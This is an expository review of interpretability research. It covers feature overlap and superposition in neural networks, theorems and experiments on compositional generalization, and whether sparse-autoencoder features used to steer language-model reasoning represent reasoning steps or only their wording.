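The best general-purpose models now score near the maximum on hard mathematics tests, though their developers are not known to have trained them for sparse weights or orthogonal features. Some are also used on research problems. *AI #196*, a November 2026 newsletter by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

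If frontier models have the same kind of internals as the open models that researchers can examine, overlap does not prevent very advanced reasoning. Outside researchers cannot check this, because the companies do not publish the weights. A frontier model could have far less harmful overlap than a small open one because it is wider, or because its training happened to separate the features that it uses together.

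High scores also measure a whole system, not a single pass through a network. A model that writes thousands of tokens can correct its earlier mistakes, and a proof checker rejects every attempt with a gap in it. Interference between features could therefore cause errors at many steps but leave the final score close to perfect, while making reasoning longer, failed attempts more common and computing costs higher. So the scores are evidence against the claim that models need non-overlapping features to reason well, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model of the same size with less overlap would make fewer mistakes.

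### An experiment that would isolate overlap

To show that overlap causes a reasoning error, researchers would have to change the overlap between particular features and keep everything else the same. They could choose pairs of features that a language model needs at the same time, such as "given away" and the number of boxes in the pencil problem, and then continue training three copies of the model on the same text. A penalty would push each pair's directions apart in the first copy and together in the second. In the third, a penalty of the same size would act on pairs that the test questions don't involve. All three copies should end with the same next-token loss and do equally well on questions that need only one feature of a pair.

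If overlap is the cause, errors should become more common as the chosen directions move closer, but only on questions that need both features. The errors should also be predictable. If "given away" leaks into the readout for "received", a model that misses the correct answer of 31 should tend to answer 41 rather than an unrelated number. Subtracting the leak where a later layer reads the feature should restore the right answer. This last check would distinguish interference from poor learning of one of the concepts, which Lu and colleagues' correlation cannot do.

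Nobody appears to have directly changed how much a language model's features overlap and measured the effect on its reasoning errors. Gorton and Lewis changed superposition, but in toy models, and they measured the effect on adversarial attacks. Miller and colleagues came closest by penalizing overlap, which did not significantly change accuracy on GSM8K. But the penalties applied to the whole dictionary, so the overlap between the features that matter for a given problem may have changed very little. The model's thresholds may also have been removing most of the interference already on such familiar questions.

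## Whether new combinations require separate features

Compositional generalization is a model's ability to handle familiar elements in combinations missing from its training. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove that under certain conditions, if a model has this ability, each concept must make its own contribution to the representation, at right angles to the contributions of the other concepts.

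### Three requirements on a grid of colours and shapes

The theorem covers models that turn an image into a vector, called an embedding. A separate readout then classifies the embedding by each concept. Suppose every image shows one square or circle that is either red or blue, which gives four combinations. If the embeddings lie in a plane, a linear readout divides the plane with one straight line for colour and another for shape.

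Divisibility means that the readout assigns a region to every combination, so some part of the plane would be read as "blue circle". Two crossing lines divide the plane into four regions, enough for the grid. Three lines make at most seven, one too few for the eight combinations of three two-valued concepts. In general, *k* concepts need an embedding with at least *k* dimensions, however many values each concept can take.

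Transferability means that a readout trained on only some combinations classifies all of them correctly. Stability means that the readout also gives the same probabilities no matter which permitted training set was used. If a readout trained without blue circles gives an image a 90% chance of being red, a readout trained without red circles must do the same.

The theorem allows two kinds of training set. One contains exactly one more than half of the combinations. The other contains one combination plus every combination that differs from it in one concept. On the grid, any three of the four combinations form a training set of both kinds.

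### Why the requirements lead to right angles

The proof assumes that gradient descent trains the readout on the cross-entropy loss. When a straight line can separate two classes, this training gradually approaches the line with the widest margin on either side. The table shows the line it would learn to separate red from blue in a small example. The red square is at (0, 0) and the blue square at (2, 0), while the circles have three possible arrangements. Objects to the right of the line count as blue.

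| Red circle, blue circle | Angle between colour and shape | Line learned without the red circle | Line learned without the blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), (2, 2) | 90° | *x* = 1 | *x* = 1 |
| (0.5, 2), (2.5, 2) | 76° | *x* = 1 | 4*x* − *y* = 4 |
| (2, 2), (4, 2) | 45° | *x* = 1 | *x* − *y* = 1 |

The angle is between the step from red to blue and the step from square to circle. At 45 degrees, a readout trained without the red circle puts the line at *x* = 1, so it misclassifies the red circle at (2, 2) as blue. At 76 degrees, the readout classifies every missing combination correctly, but the line depends on which combination was missing, so the readout is not stable. Only the rectangle in the first row meets all the requirements.

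The general proof has four steps, which are easiest to follow on the grid:

1. In any three of the four combinations, one colour has only a single example. The widest-margin line always leaves a lone example exactly on the edge of the margin.
2. Stability makes the line the same for every training set, and each combination is the lone example of its colour in one of them. All four embeddings therefore lie on the edges of the margin, and changing an object's shape does not change its colour score.
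3. The line is perpendicular to the shortest path from the lone example to the examples of the other colour. The proof shows that this path ends at the object with the same shape. Changing red to blue therefore shifts the embedding by the same vector for squares and circles, which makes every embedding the sum of a colour part and a shape part.
4. The colour shift is perpendicular to the colour line, while a change of shape moves the embedding parallel to that line. The two shifts are therefore at right angles.

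The theorem doesn't constrain the angle between two values of the same concept, such as red and blue. The penalties in OrtSAE and in the work of Miller and colleagues are stricter here, because they push all directions apart.

### How far the theorem reaches

Stability is the strongest assumption. The 76-degree arrangement doesn't satisfy it but still handles every new combination correctly, so concepts in a model can overlap somewhat without causing mistakes. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an ideal that real models may meet only approximately.

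The proof also covers only linear readouts and concepts with two values. It assumes that the embeddings are fixed and only the readout is retrained, so it does not explain how a model would learn to embed a blue circle correctly without having seen one.

The theorem also requires that the concepts can occur in every combination, and this condition matters more for language models. With a linear readout, the largest Gemma 3 model could support at most 5,376 such concepts, one for each dimension of its residual stream. But most combinations of a language model's features never arise, so the theorem does not show that all its features must be orthogonal. It is more relevant to small groups of features that a task combines freely.

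The converse also holds in the theorem's setting. If the embeddings are sums of orthogonal parts, a readout trained on a permitted set will classify every combination correctly. But this guarantee covers only linear classification, and a network may need to use its representations in more complicated ways.

### What existing vision models look like

Uselis and colleagues measured how close existing models come to this geometry, using images that varied in properties such as shape, size, position and colour. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images paired with text, and DINO, which learns from images alone.

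For each value of a property, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all the images with that value. They then checked how well a sum of these averages reproduced each embedding. The sums explained roughly 40–60% of the variation, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline, so the embeddings are only partly additive. Shifts for different properties had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model, so training seems to bring the shifts closer to right angles with each other.

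The researchers trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on new ones. Models with more additive embeddings were more accurate on all three image sets. This is a correlation across models, and better training could improve both additivity and accuracy without one causing the other. The two measures are also not fully independent, because the readouts determine which part of the embedding the additivity score covers. Recognizing the properties of an image is a single step, so the results give little direct evidence about multi-step reasoning in language.

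### Separate inputs that a network mixes again

Results are mixed on whether disentangled representations, which store each factor of an image separately, help models handle new combinations of those factors, as vision researchers have long hoped. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, cite studies from 2017 and 2018 that found benefits, and others from 2017 and 2019 that found no benefit or even harm. They also cite Montero and colleagues (2021, 2022), who concluded that a model's ability to combine familiar factors can be largely unrelated to how disentangled its representations are.

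Liang and colleagues separated the factors in advance to rule out poor separation as the explanation. They gave a network the *x* and *y* coordinates of a point through separate input neurons and trained it to draw a blurred dot there. The training images left out every dot in one region, such as the centre, but included every individual value of *x* and *y*.

When the researchers gave the network coordinates in the missing region, it usually drew several dots instead of one. It had memorized the training images and was adding those that shared a coordinate with the new point. For a dot at (14, 14), it might add the image of a dot at (14, 3) to the image of one at (3, 14). The inputs were completely disentangled, but the later layers mixed the two coordinates.

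This does not contradict the theorem, because a linear readout could still recover *x* and *y* from those inputs. Drawing a dot is harder because a pixel should light up only if both coordinates match, and no sum of an *x* part and a *y* part can express that condition.

One of the two remedies Liang and colleagues found was to add training images of stripes, with a vertical stripe for each value of *x* and a horizontal one for each value of *y*. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross at new positions. When the training images also included some dots, the network learned to keep only the point where the stripes meet. A threshold is enough for this, since the sum of two stripes is highest where they cross.

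Including stripes also reduced the number of training images needed to reach 90% accuracy. With dots alone, that number grew with the cube of the image's width, so doubling the width required about eight times as many images. With stripes included, doubling the width required about twice as many.

The other remedy changed the network so that each coordinate value had its own image-sized pattern, and penalized complicated patterns. The patterns became stripes, and the network could then draw dots in the missing region. In both cases, the network had to keep the factors separate in the form required for the output, and separating them at the input was not enough. Liang and colleagues note that they tested this only on a toy problem and that extending it to language models is an open question.

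### Building the separation into a network

Changing a network's architecture gives more direct evidence about whether separation helps. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 image classifiers on six datasets. They showed that the results depend heavily on what counts as a new combination. On two datasets, most models were almost always right when a test image shared several properties with some training image, but did much worse when it shared only one.

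A model can pass the easier test without fully separating the properties. If it stores size and shape together, it can still recognize a small blue cube after seeing small cubes in other colours, but it has nothing stored for small cubes if it has never seen one.

The researchers then compared three designs. A standard network computed all the properties together. A second design gave each property its own first layer and sent the results separately through later layers with shared weights. A third used a separate network for each property. The table shows their accuracy on new combinations for four of the datasets. An image counts as correct only if the model identified every property.

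| Dataset | Standard network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Extra parameters | None | 6–16% | 300–600% |

Separate first layers raised accuracy by about 23 percentage points on average across all six datasets. The design added few parameters, so extra size is unlikely to explain the gain. The experiment is good evidence that separate processing causes better generalization in these classifiers. It does not isolate the effect of orthogonal features, because the new designs also change how the network learns each property.

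Even completely separate networks got a quarter to a half of the images in the table wrong. Their representations of two properties cannot overlap, but each network still receives the whole image, so the one for shape can learn to rely on colour. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither design guarantees complete independence. Both designs also need a label for every property during training, and nobody has a complete list of such labels for language.

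### Why probes and autoencoders miss new combinations

Researchers often use linear readouts, called probes, to find out what a language model represents. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that superposition can make a probe accurate on familiar combinations but wrong on new ones. The three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show how this happens.

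Suppose the training data contains features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The probe has to report whether feature 1 has a strength above 0.5. The only linear rule that is always right on this data checks whether the strength of feature 1 minus the strength of feature 3 is above 0.5. The subtraction causes no errors in training, because one of the two features is always absent. But if feature 1 has strength 0.9 and feature 3 has strength 0.6, the difference is 0.3, and the probe wrongly reports that feature 1 is below 0.5.

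The activation still contains the right answer, because the subtract-and-rescale rule for these arrows gives exactly 0.9, 0 and 0.6. So the theorem's limit on the number of concepts applies to the linear probe, but a nonlinear decoder can exceed it by relying on one feature always being absent. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that, with a million concepts and 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. These figures are rough because they set the constants in the formulas to 1.

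The researchers tested several decoders on artificial activations with between 50 and 10,000 features, leaving certain combinations out of the training data. One decoder, FISTA, works on each activation separately. It starts with every feature at zero and repeatedly adjusts their strengths until a few features reproduce the activation. When FISTA was given the true feature directions, its output gave about 97% accuracy on new combinations for every number of features tested, so superposition does not make the task impossible.

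Learning the directions was harder. When FISTA had to learn them too, accuracy was 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more features, it learned poor directions and its accuracy fell below the probe's. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size, and more training data did not close the gap.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested which part of the autoencoder was responsible by keeping its learned directions and replacing its encoder with FISTA. This barely helped, although FISTA worked well with the true directions, so they concluded that wrong directions were the main problem. Because they changed one part at a time, this is causal evidence about why the autoencoders fail. A language model's own layers may read features differently, so the result does not show that they fail in the same way.

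They also tried the methods on eight text-classification tasks using activations from Gemma 2 2B. Average accuracy was 95.8% for FISTA with learned directions, 95.6% for a probe on the original activations and 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder. These results show that FISTA is practical for a real model, but they do not test its main advantage because the tasks included no new combinations. The researchers know of no public benchmark that deliberately leaves out combinations of concepts in ordinary text.

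### Predicting a language model's errors from angles

Lu and colleagues come closer to testing whether geometry affects a language model's own answers. They estimate a vector for each concept in a question, then add up each vector's absolute cosine similarities with the others. Their interference score is the largest of these totals divided by the number of concepts. If three concepts have pairwise similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the largest total is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and the score is about 0.27.

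They first used the score on small transformers trained from scratch on SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. One model, with a 12-dimensional residual stream, was trained on 4% of the distinct commands and got 70% of the test commands right. The correlation between interference and correct answers was −0.28. Two other measures predicted errors less well: how often the concepts had appeared in training (a correlation of −0.11) and how often they had appeared together (−0.14). Interference was the best of the three predictors in 11 of 13 settings.

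Another experiment suggests that little of this predictive power is specific to each model. Lu and colleagues compared 75 models trained on the same commands from different random starting points. They predicted each model's errors 75 times, using the angles from a different model each time, and ranked the predictions from worst to best. The prediction from the model's own angles ranked 42nd on average, when chance would give 38th, so another model's angles were nearly as useful. All the models may have learned similar harmful overlaps, or the training data may have made the same commands difficult for all of them.

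The researchers then tested existing language models on questions that require two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They included a question only if the model could answer both parts separately. Llama 3.2 3B still got 78% of the combined questions wrong.

Ranking the questions by interference helped to find these errors. On a measure where a perfect ranking scores 1, the interference ranking scored 0.873, while a random one would score 0.784. For individual questions, the correlation between interference and correct answers was −0.21, so interference accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Averaging over groups of questions with similar interference scores raised the size of the correlation to above 0.85. Interference is therefore better at finding difficult groups of questions than at predicting whether a particular answer will be correct. OLMo 7B and Qwen2.5 14B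 showed similar patterns.

The result depends on first subtracting the average vector for each cluster of similar prompts. Without this step, the correlation reversed to +0.18. Lu and colleagues explain that clusters differ in both their typical interference and their difficulty, which hides the pattern within each cluster. This is a plausible reason for the correction, but they chose the clusters by inspecting the representations, and that choice could affect the result.

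They also tested whether models could recall facts in ten languages other than English. To measure interference, they compared the vector for an English question with directions along which vectors for text in the other language vary strongly. In Llama 3.2 3B, more interference went with more errors in every language, with correlations from −0.08 for Chinese to −0.29 for Dutch. In Qwen2.5 14B, the interference score did no better than the baseline for Chinese, possibly because the model can recall facts directly in Chinese without going through English.

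None of these tests changed an angle to see whether the answer changed, so the evidence is correlational. In the two-fact test, each vector also represents a whole question, not one feature. Two questions can have similar vectors because they share a feature, even if all the model's features are orthogonal. For example, if one question activates features A and B equally and another activates B and C equally, their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The model may therefore make errors because it confuses similar questions, even if its features don't overlap.

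### Parts, roles and operations

Even perfectly separate features do not record which parts belong together, a limitation known as the binding problem. Suppose a model represents a picture by adding orthogonal vectors for each color and shape in it. A red square and a blue circle give red + square + blue + circle. A blue square and a red circle give the same sum, so no readout can tell the two pictures apart.

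Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of concepts does not capture which properties belong to which objects or how objects relate. Their example is a picture of a cat on a person and a picture of a person on a cat. Their theorem applies to recognizing that both pictures contain a person, but not to determining whether the cat or the person is on top.

One way to bind parts together is to multiply their vectors, which dates to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's work in 1990. The products form a table with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. A red square and a blue circle fill two cells, while a blue square and a red circle fill the other two. A later step finds the red object's shape by reading the red row.

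Orthogonality makes this reading exact. If the vectors for red and blue had a dot product of 0.3, reading the red row would return the square's vector plus 0.3 times the circle's vector. So separate features can make binding more accurate, but the multiplication is what records which colour goes with which shape.

The model must also apply the right operations in the right order, and it can make mistakes here even without interference between features. In the pencil problem, the right calculation is 3 × 12 − 5. A model could represent all three numbers perfectly but swap the roles of the boxes and the gift, and calculate 5 × 12 − 3 = 57. Or it could assign the roles correctly but subtract before multiplying, and get 3 × (12 − 5) = 21.

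Some errors on SCAN seem to be of this kind. Among failures on the shortest commands, Lu and colleagues found cases such as a model outputting three jumps for "jump twice". They attribute many of these failures to confusion about the operation, and interference predicted errors less well on these commands.

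## Whether sparse features carry reasoning or only its wording

Several groups report finding features for reasoning operations, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach, with sparse autoencoders and using them to get more correct answers. If the features do represent these operations, researchers could strengthen them when the model needs them, which would be a clear case of readable internals improving reliability. But written reasoning has a recognizable vocabulary, so it is easy to mistake a feature that responds to "wait" or "therefore" for one that represents checking a result or drawing an inference.

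### How researchers find and steer reasoning features

Researchers usually run a model on reasoning and on other text, then rank its autoencoder features by how much more active they are on the reasoning. They then steer the model with the highest-ranked features by changing the residual stream *x* at every new token to

*x′* = *x* + *γ* *f*max *w*

Here *w* is the feature's direction, *f*max is its highest activation on a reference text, and *γ* sets the strength. A positive *γ* amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The last step is to measure how accuracy and answer length change.

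Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They ranked its features by their connection with ten words that suggest uncertainty, reflection or exploration. These words were much more common in the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1 than in ordinary worked solutions to the same problems. A feature scored highly if much of its activity fell within a few tokens of these words, especially if it was active around many of them. After reading examples, the researchers judged 46 of the 200 highest-scoring features to be reasoning features.

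They tested the most promising features on AIME 2024 (a competition for strong high-school mathematicians), MATH-500 (a broader set of maths problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The table shows four of the seven features and the average answer length in thousands of tokens.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
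| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The largest AIME gain the paper reports, 13.4 percentage points, and the largest increase in answer length, 18.5%, come from different features. Feature 61104 gave the best AIME score with slightly shorter answers, so extra length does not explain that gain. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 13.4 points is four problems, and this was the best result among seven features. The MATH-500 gains are not fully independent evidence, because the researchers used the same benchmark to set the steering strength and to look for promising features. Of the 46 features, only 9 raised MATH-500 accuracy by at least half a point, which is two or three problems out of 500, and 8 lowered it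 by up to 4 points.

Galichin and colleagues also found that these features exist in the reasoning model but not in the base model. This is consistent with the features doing reasoning, but a feature for the word "wait" would probably show the same pattern, since it is more useful in a model that often writes "wait".

### Steering towards a strategy

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chose features by their effect on the output. They looked for features that control five strategies: rereading the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying a result in another way, and trying out a hypothesis. They first kept only features that strongly raise the scores of words typical of a strategy, such as "another" and "approach" for verification, which removed more than 99% of the 65,536 features. They then steered with each remaining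 feature on 50 test cases and kept the one that most often made the strategy more prominent, as judged by a language model.

Across two models with 8 billion parameters, the chosen features succeeded in 76% of cases on AIME problems and 87% on GPQA. Ordinary steering vectors, which researchers compute by subtracting average activations without the strategy from those with it, succeeded in 62% and 72%. Directly raising the scores of the strategy's keywords succeeded in 41% and 49%. In one example, raising the score of "another" produced the phrase "check m=another value", and the model carried on as before, whereas steering with the feature led it to try a different approach.

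So the features do more than insert a keyword, but they may still work by changing the wording. In their main experiments, Fang and colleagues steered at the last layer. No later layer can use the added features, so apart from a rescaling, the only immediate effect is to change the scores of the possible next tokens. The reasoning changes because the tokens the model generates become part of its input. In one model, steering worked about as well at any layer past the 20th, so the method doesn't depend on using the last layer. But the main results show that certain shifts in word choice can redirect reasoning, and they don't show that the features carry out the strategies.

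The researchers also tested whether steering could correct mistakes. They sampled eight answers to each problem, kept the wrong ones, and added "wait" at the end of the reasoning so that the model would continue. A small trained network chose which feature to amplify. These are the shares of wrong answers that each method corrected:

| Model and benchmark | "Wait" alone | Steering vector | Autoencoder feature |
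|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 21% | 22% | 33% |
| R1-Llama-8B, AIME 2025 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| R1-Llama-8B, GPQA | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 7% | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 5% | 8% | 12% |

The share of wrong answers that steering corrects is on average 7 percentage points higher than with "wait" alone, though the paper's abstract calls this gain an improvement in accuracy. R1-Llama-8B got 495 of its 4,000 answers on MATH-500 wrong, so correcting an extra 12% of them would raise its overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. That estimate assumes someone knows which answers are wrong, or that steering never makes a right one wrong.

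The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, starting again. If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the test includes the two failures, but a new attempt would probably succeed about three quarters of the time. The results therefore show that steering is better than continuing a flawed answer, but not that it is better than using the same computation to generate new samples.

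Suppressing a feature had a similarly small effect on accuracy. When the researchers subtracted the verification feature throughout R1-Llama-8B's answers to AIME 2024, the model verified its results 9 times per answer instead of 13. Its reasoning was about 14% shorter, and it solved one fewer of the 30 problems.

### Neurons that separate right answers from wrong ones

Reasoning and ordinary text differ in style, so comparing them can identify features of wording instead of reasoning. Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* by comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same question. They used the model's own MLP neurons instead of an autoencoder. They kept neurons whose average activation was positive in correct attempts and negative in incorrect ones, or the reverse, and pushed the strongest of these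 towards their values in correct attempts. They applied this steering only when a separate predictor indicated that the model would fail.

With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 60.9% on AIME 2024 and from 40.9% to 54.5% on AIME 2025. The researchers had set aside some of the problems to find the neurons. The percentages fit test sets of 23 and 22 problems, so each gain is three more correct answers. On a larger set of AIME problems, which gives better evidence, accuracy rose from 47.3% to 52.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 68.7% to 76.7% for Qwen3-4B. These gains fit 8 and 12 more correct answers out of 150. On the easier GSM8K problems, Qwen3-1.7B gained less than one point.

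Steering random neurons made the model worse, so the choice of neurons matters. Steering neurons found on AIME also helped slightly on programming tasks, where much of the wording is different. Dong and colleagues report that the method compares well with stronger ways of using extra computation at test time. This is some of the better evidence that changing a model's activations can make its answers more reliable, but it comes from ordinary neurons in dense models. It also doesn't show what the neurons do. They could track confidence or hesitation, which may differ between right and wrong attempts.

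### Whether the gains depend on sparse features

Simple steering vectors can produce gains of a similar size. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) reports an improvement of up to 6.6 points, again four more correct answers, on two years of AIME problems with the same Llama model that Galichin and colleagues used. *AxBench* (2025) finds that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering in general. But Fang and colleagues show that carefully selected autoencoder features can beat steering vectors at controlling a strategy, so the result seems to depend heavily on how researchers choose the features.

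In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), autoencoder steering raised a reasoning model's accuracy by 3.3 and 4.8 points on two sets of problems, but by only 1.7 points on a third, where two other models did not improve significantly. The steered answers were longer and explored more lines of reasoning, so some of the benefit could also come from the model having more text to work with.

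The number of apparent reasoning features also predicts performance poorly. *Resa* (2025) trains a model to reason using an autoencoder at one layer, and counts the features that are active only at the markers around the model's reasoning. The layer with the most such features, five, gave 47.7%, while a layer with none gave the best result, 49.4%.

### How "wait" can look like checking

Suppose a feature is active only on the word "wait". The table compares its activity with whether each passage checks a result.

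| Passage | Checks a result? | Feature active? |
|---|---|---|
| "3 × 12 is 38. Wait, it's 36." | Yes | Yes |
| "The shop sells pencils in boxes of 12." | No | No |
| "Wait outside until the shop opens." | No | Yes |
| "3 × 12 is 38. That's wrong, it's 36." | Yes | No |

A researcher who compares typical reasoning with typical web text will mostly see passages like the first two. If 80% of the reasoning passages and 5% of the web passages contain "wait", the feature will separate the two groups very well.

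Steering could then seem to confirm the mistake. Amplifying the feature makes the model write "wait" more often. Because a correction usually follows that word in the model's training text, the model may then look for an error and find one. Accuracy would rise even though the feature contains no information about what to check or how. The correction experiment of Fang and colleagues shows that this is realistic. Adding the word itself, without changing the model's internals, led R1-Llama-8B to correct 21% of its wrong answers on MATH-500. Passages like the last two can expose the confusion, but researchers have to look for them deliberately.

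### The word-insertion test

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a large scale. They count a feature as a reasoning feature only if it is more active on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive when other text merely contains words typical of reasoning, and stays active when the reasoning is reworded.

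They studied 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using six models from the Gemma and Llama families. One was the model Galichin and colleagues had studied, with the same autoencoder. The reasoning text came from worked maths problems and questions on many subjects, and the comparison text came from a large general collection. For each feature, they took its highest activation in each 64-token passage and calculated Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between its averages on reasoning and on other text, divided by the typical spread. A feature that averages 6 on reasoning and 4 on other text, with a spread of 2 in both, has a *d* of 1. The 100 highest-ranked features in each combination had an average *d* of about 0.7 to 1.0 in the three main models. The invented "wait" feature would reach about 2.3 if its activation were always 0 or 1.

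To test the second condition, the researchers found the words and short phrases that most strongly activated each feature. They inserted a few of these into ordinary text in several ways, sometimes with the words that usually came before them. They then calculated *d* again between the altered and original text, and classified each feature by its largest effect. The table shows how many features out of 100 fell into each class on the maths data, for three of the combinations.

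| Model and layer | Large effect (*d* ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that 45% to 90% of the features respond to a few inserted words. That range includes small effects, which are weak evidence that a feature is only about wording. If activations are normally distributed and the effect size (Cohen's *d*) is 0.2, a passage with inserted words has a higher activation than an unaltered one only 56% of the time, compared with 71% when *d* is 0.8. Counting only large effects, the share is 23% to 66% in the three main models. The test also uses each feature's largest effect across several kinds of insertion, which makes the feature more likely to be counted as responding to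 inserted words.

### The search for counterexamples

Features that responded little or not at all to inserted words could still depend on style or sentence structure. Ma and colleagues therefore had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, test 248 of these features by looking for counterexamples. Gemini examined where a feature was active, proposed what it might be detecting, and wrote two kinds of text. One kind contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and the other paraphrased reasoning that had activated the feature.

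A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half the highest level seen on the original reasoning. A paraphrase counted if it activated the feature to less than 5% of that level. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three of each kind. It then gave a verdict based on all the evidence.

None of the 248 features qualified as a reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of explanatory writing. Gemini gave 236 of the verdicts with high confidence. The share was lowest for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B on the maths data, at 14 of 20, so the conclusion is somewhat weaker for the one main model that DeepSeek had specifically trained to reason.

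This test is strict because a feature can fail on just a few passages that a capable model wrote to defeat it. A feature for French text might also miss some unusual French sentences, but the label would still be useful. The main experiments don't include features with undisputed meanings, so we can't tell how many of those would pass. Still, the test shows that the usual ranking method is not enough to support a claim about reasoning, even when a feature separates the two kinds of text well.

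### Why an autoencoder might prefer the wording

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for these results. They model the activation during reasoning as a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", plus a part that varies from one piece of reasoning to another and spreads over many directions. An autoencoder with a sparsity penalty subtracts a threshold from the strength of every feature and removes features whose strength is below it. The varying part is weaker in each direction, so it disappears much more easily than the cue.

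For example, suppose the cue has strength 1, and the varying part also has a total size of 1 but spreads randomly over 100 directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. With a threshold of 0.3, the autoencoder keeps the cue at strength 0.7. The share of the varying part's squared size that remains is at most

√(2/π) × *e*^(−*u*²/2) / *u*

where *u* is the threshold divided by the typical strength. Here *u* is 3, so at most 0.3% remains. The researchers prove a similar result for TopK, which also loses most of the varying part when it can keep only a small fraction of the directions.

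The calculation shows how an autoencoder could capture the wording and miss the reasoning, but it assumes that different pieces of reasoning share only the cue. If backtracking had a stable direction of its own, the autoencoder could keep that direction just as easily. The experiments have to determine whether such directions exist.

### What the negative result covers

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with the three highest-ranked features from one layer. None improved accuracy on AIME or GPQA. One lowered the GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A drop this large means that amplifying the feature seriously disrupted the model, although the abstract describes the changes as minimal. The drop is weak evidence about whether the feature takes part in reasoning, because steering too strongly in almost any direction can damage an answer.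 Ma and colleagues also warn against using steering to decide whether a feature encodes reasoning.

They limit their conclusion to single features that researchers select by activity. Reasoning could depend on many features together, or on features that mix wording with something more. Their results also don't directly refute Fang and colleagues, who selected features by their effect on the output. But Fang and colleagues do not report testing whether their features stay active when reasoning is paraphrased, so we can't tell from their success at steering whether those features carry reasoning or only its wording.

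One possible response is to look for features in longer stretches of text. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which cites Ma and colleagues, proposes autoencoders that operate on chunks of text instead of single tokens. One inserted word should affect such a feature less, but the feature could still respond to the style of a passage, so it would need to pass the paraphrase test too.

### Unspoken steps that change the answer

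Wording is a less likely explanation when a feature represents something that appears in neither the question nor the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for such unspoken steps in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they estimated how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects how likely the model is to produce that word, now or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get a direction for each word. Typically, about 25 of these directions were active at once.

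This description is sparse but not orthogonal, because there are more words than dimensions. The researchers did not train the models to have cleaner internal representations.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word was not in the prompt. When they swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything at right angles to both unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new step 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

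The "ant" direction might already contain some of the answer "6", in which case the swap would just insert the answer. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap took effect. The swap of the unspoken step had to come earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that later layers use the step to work out the answer.

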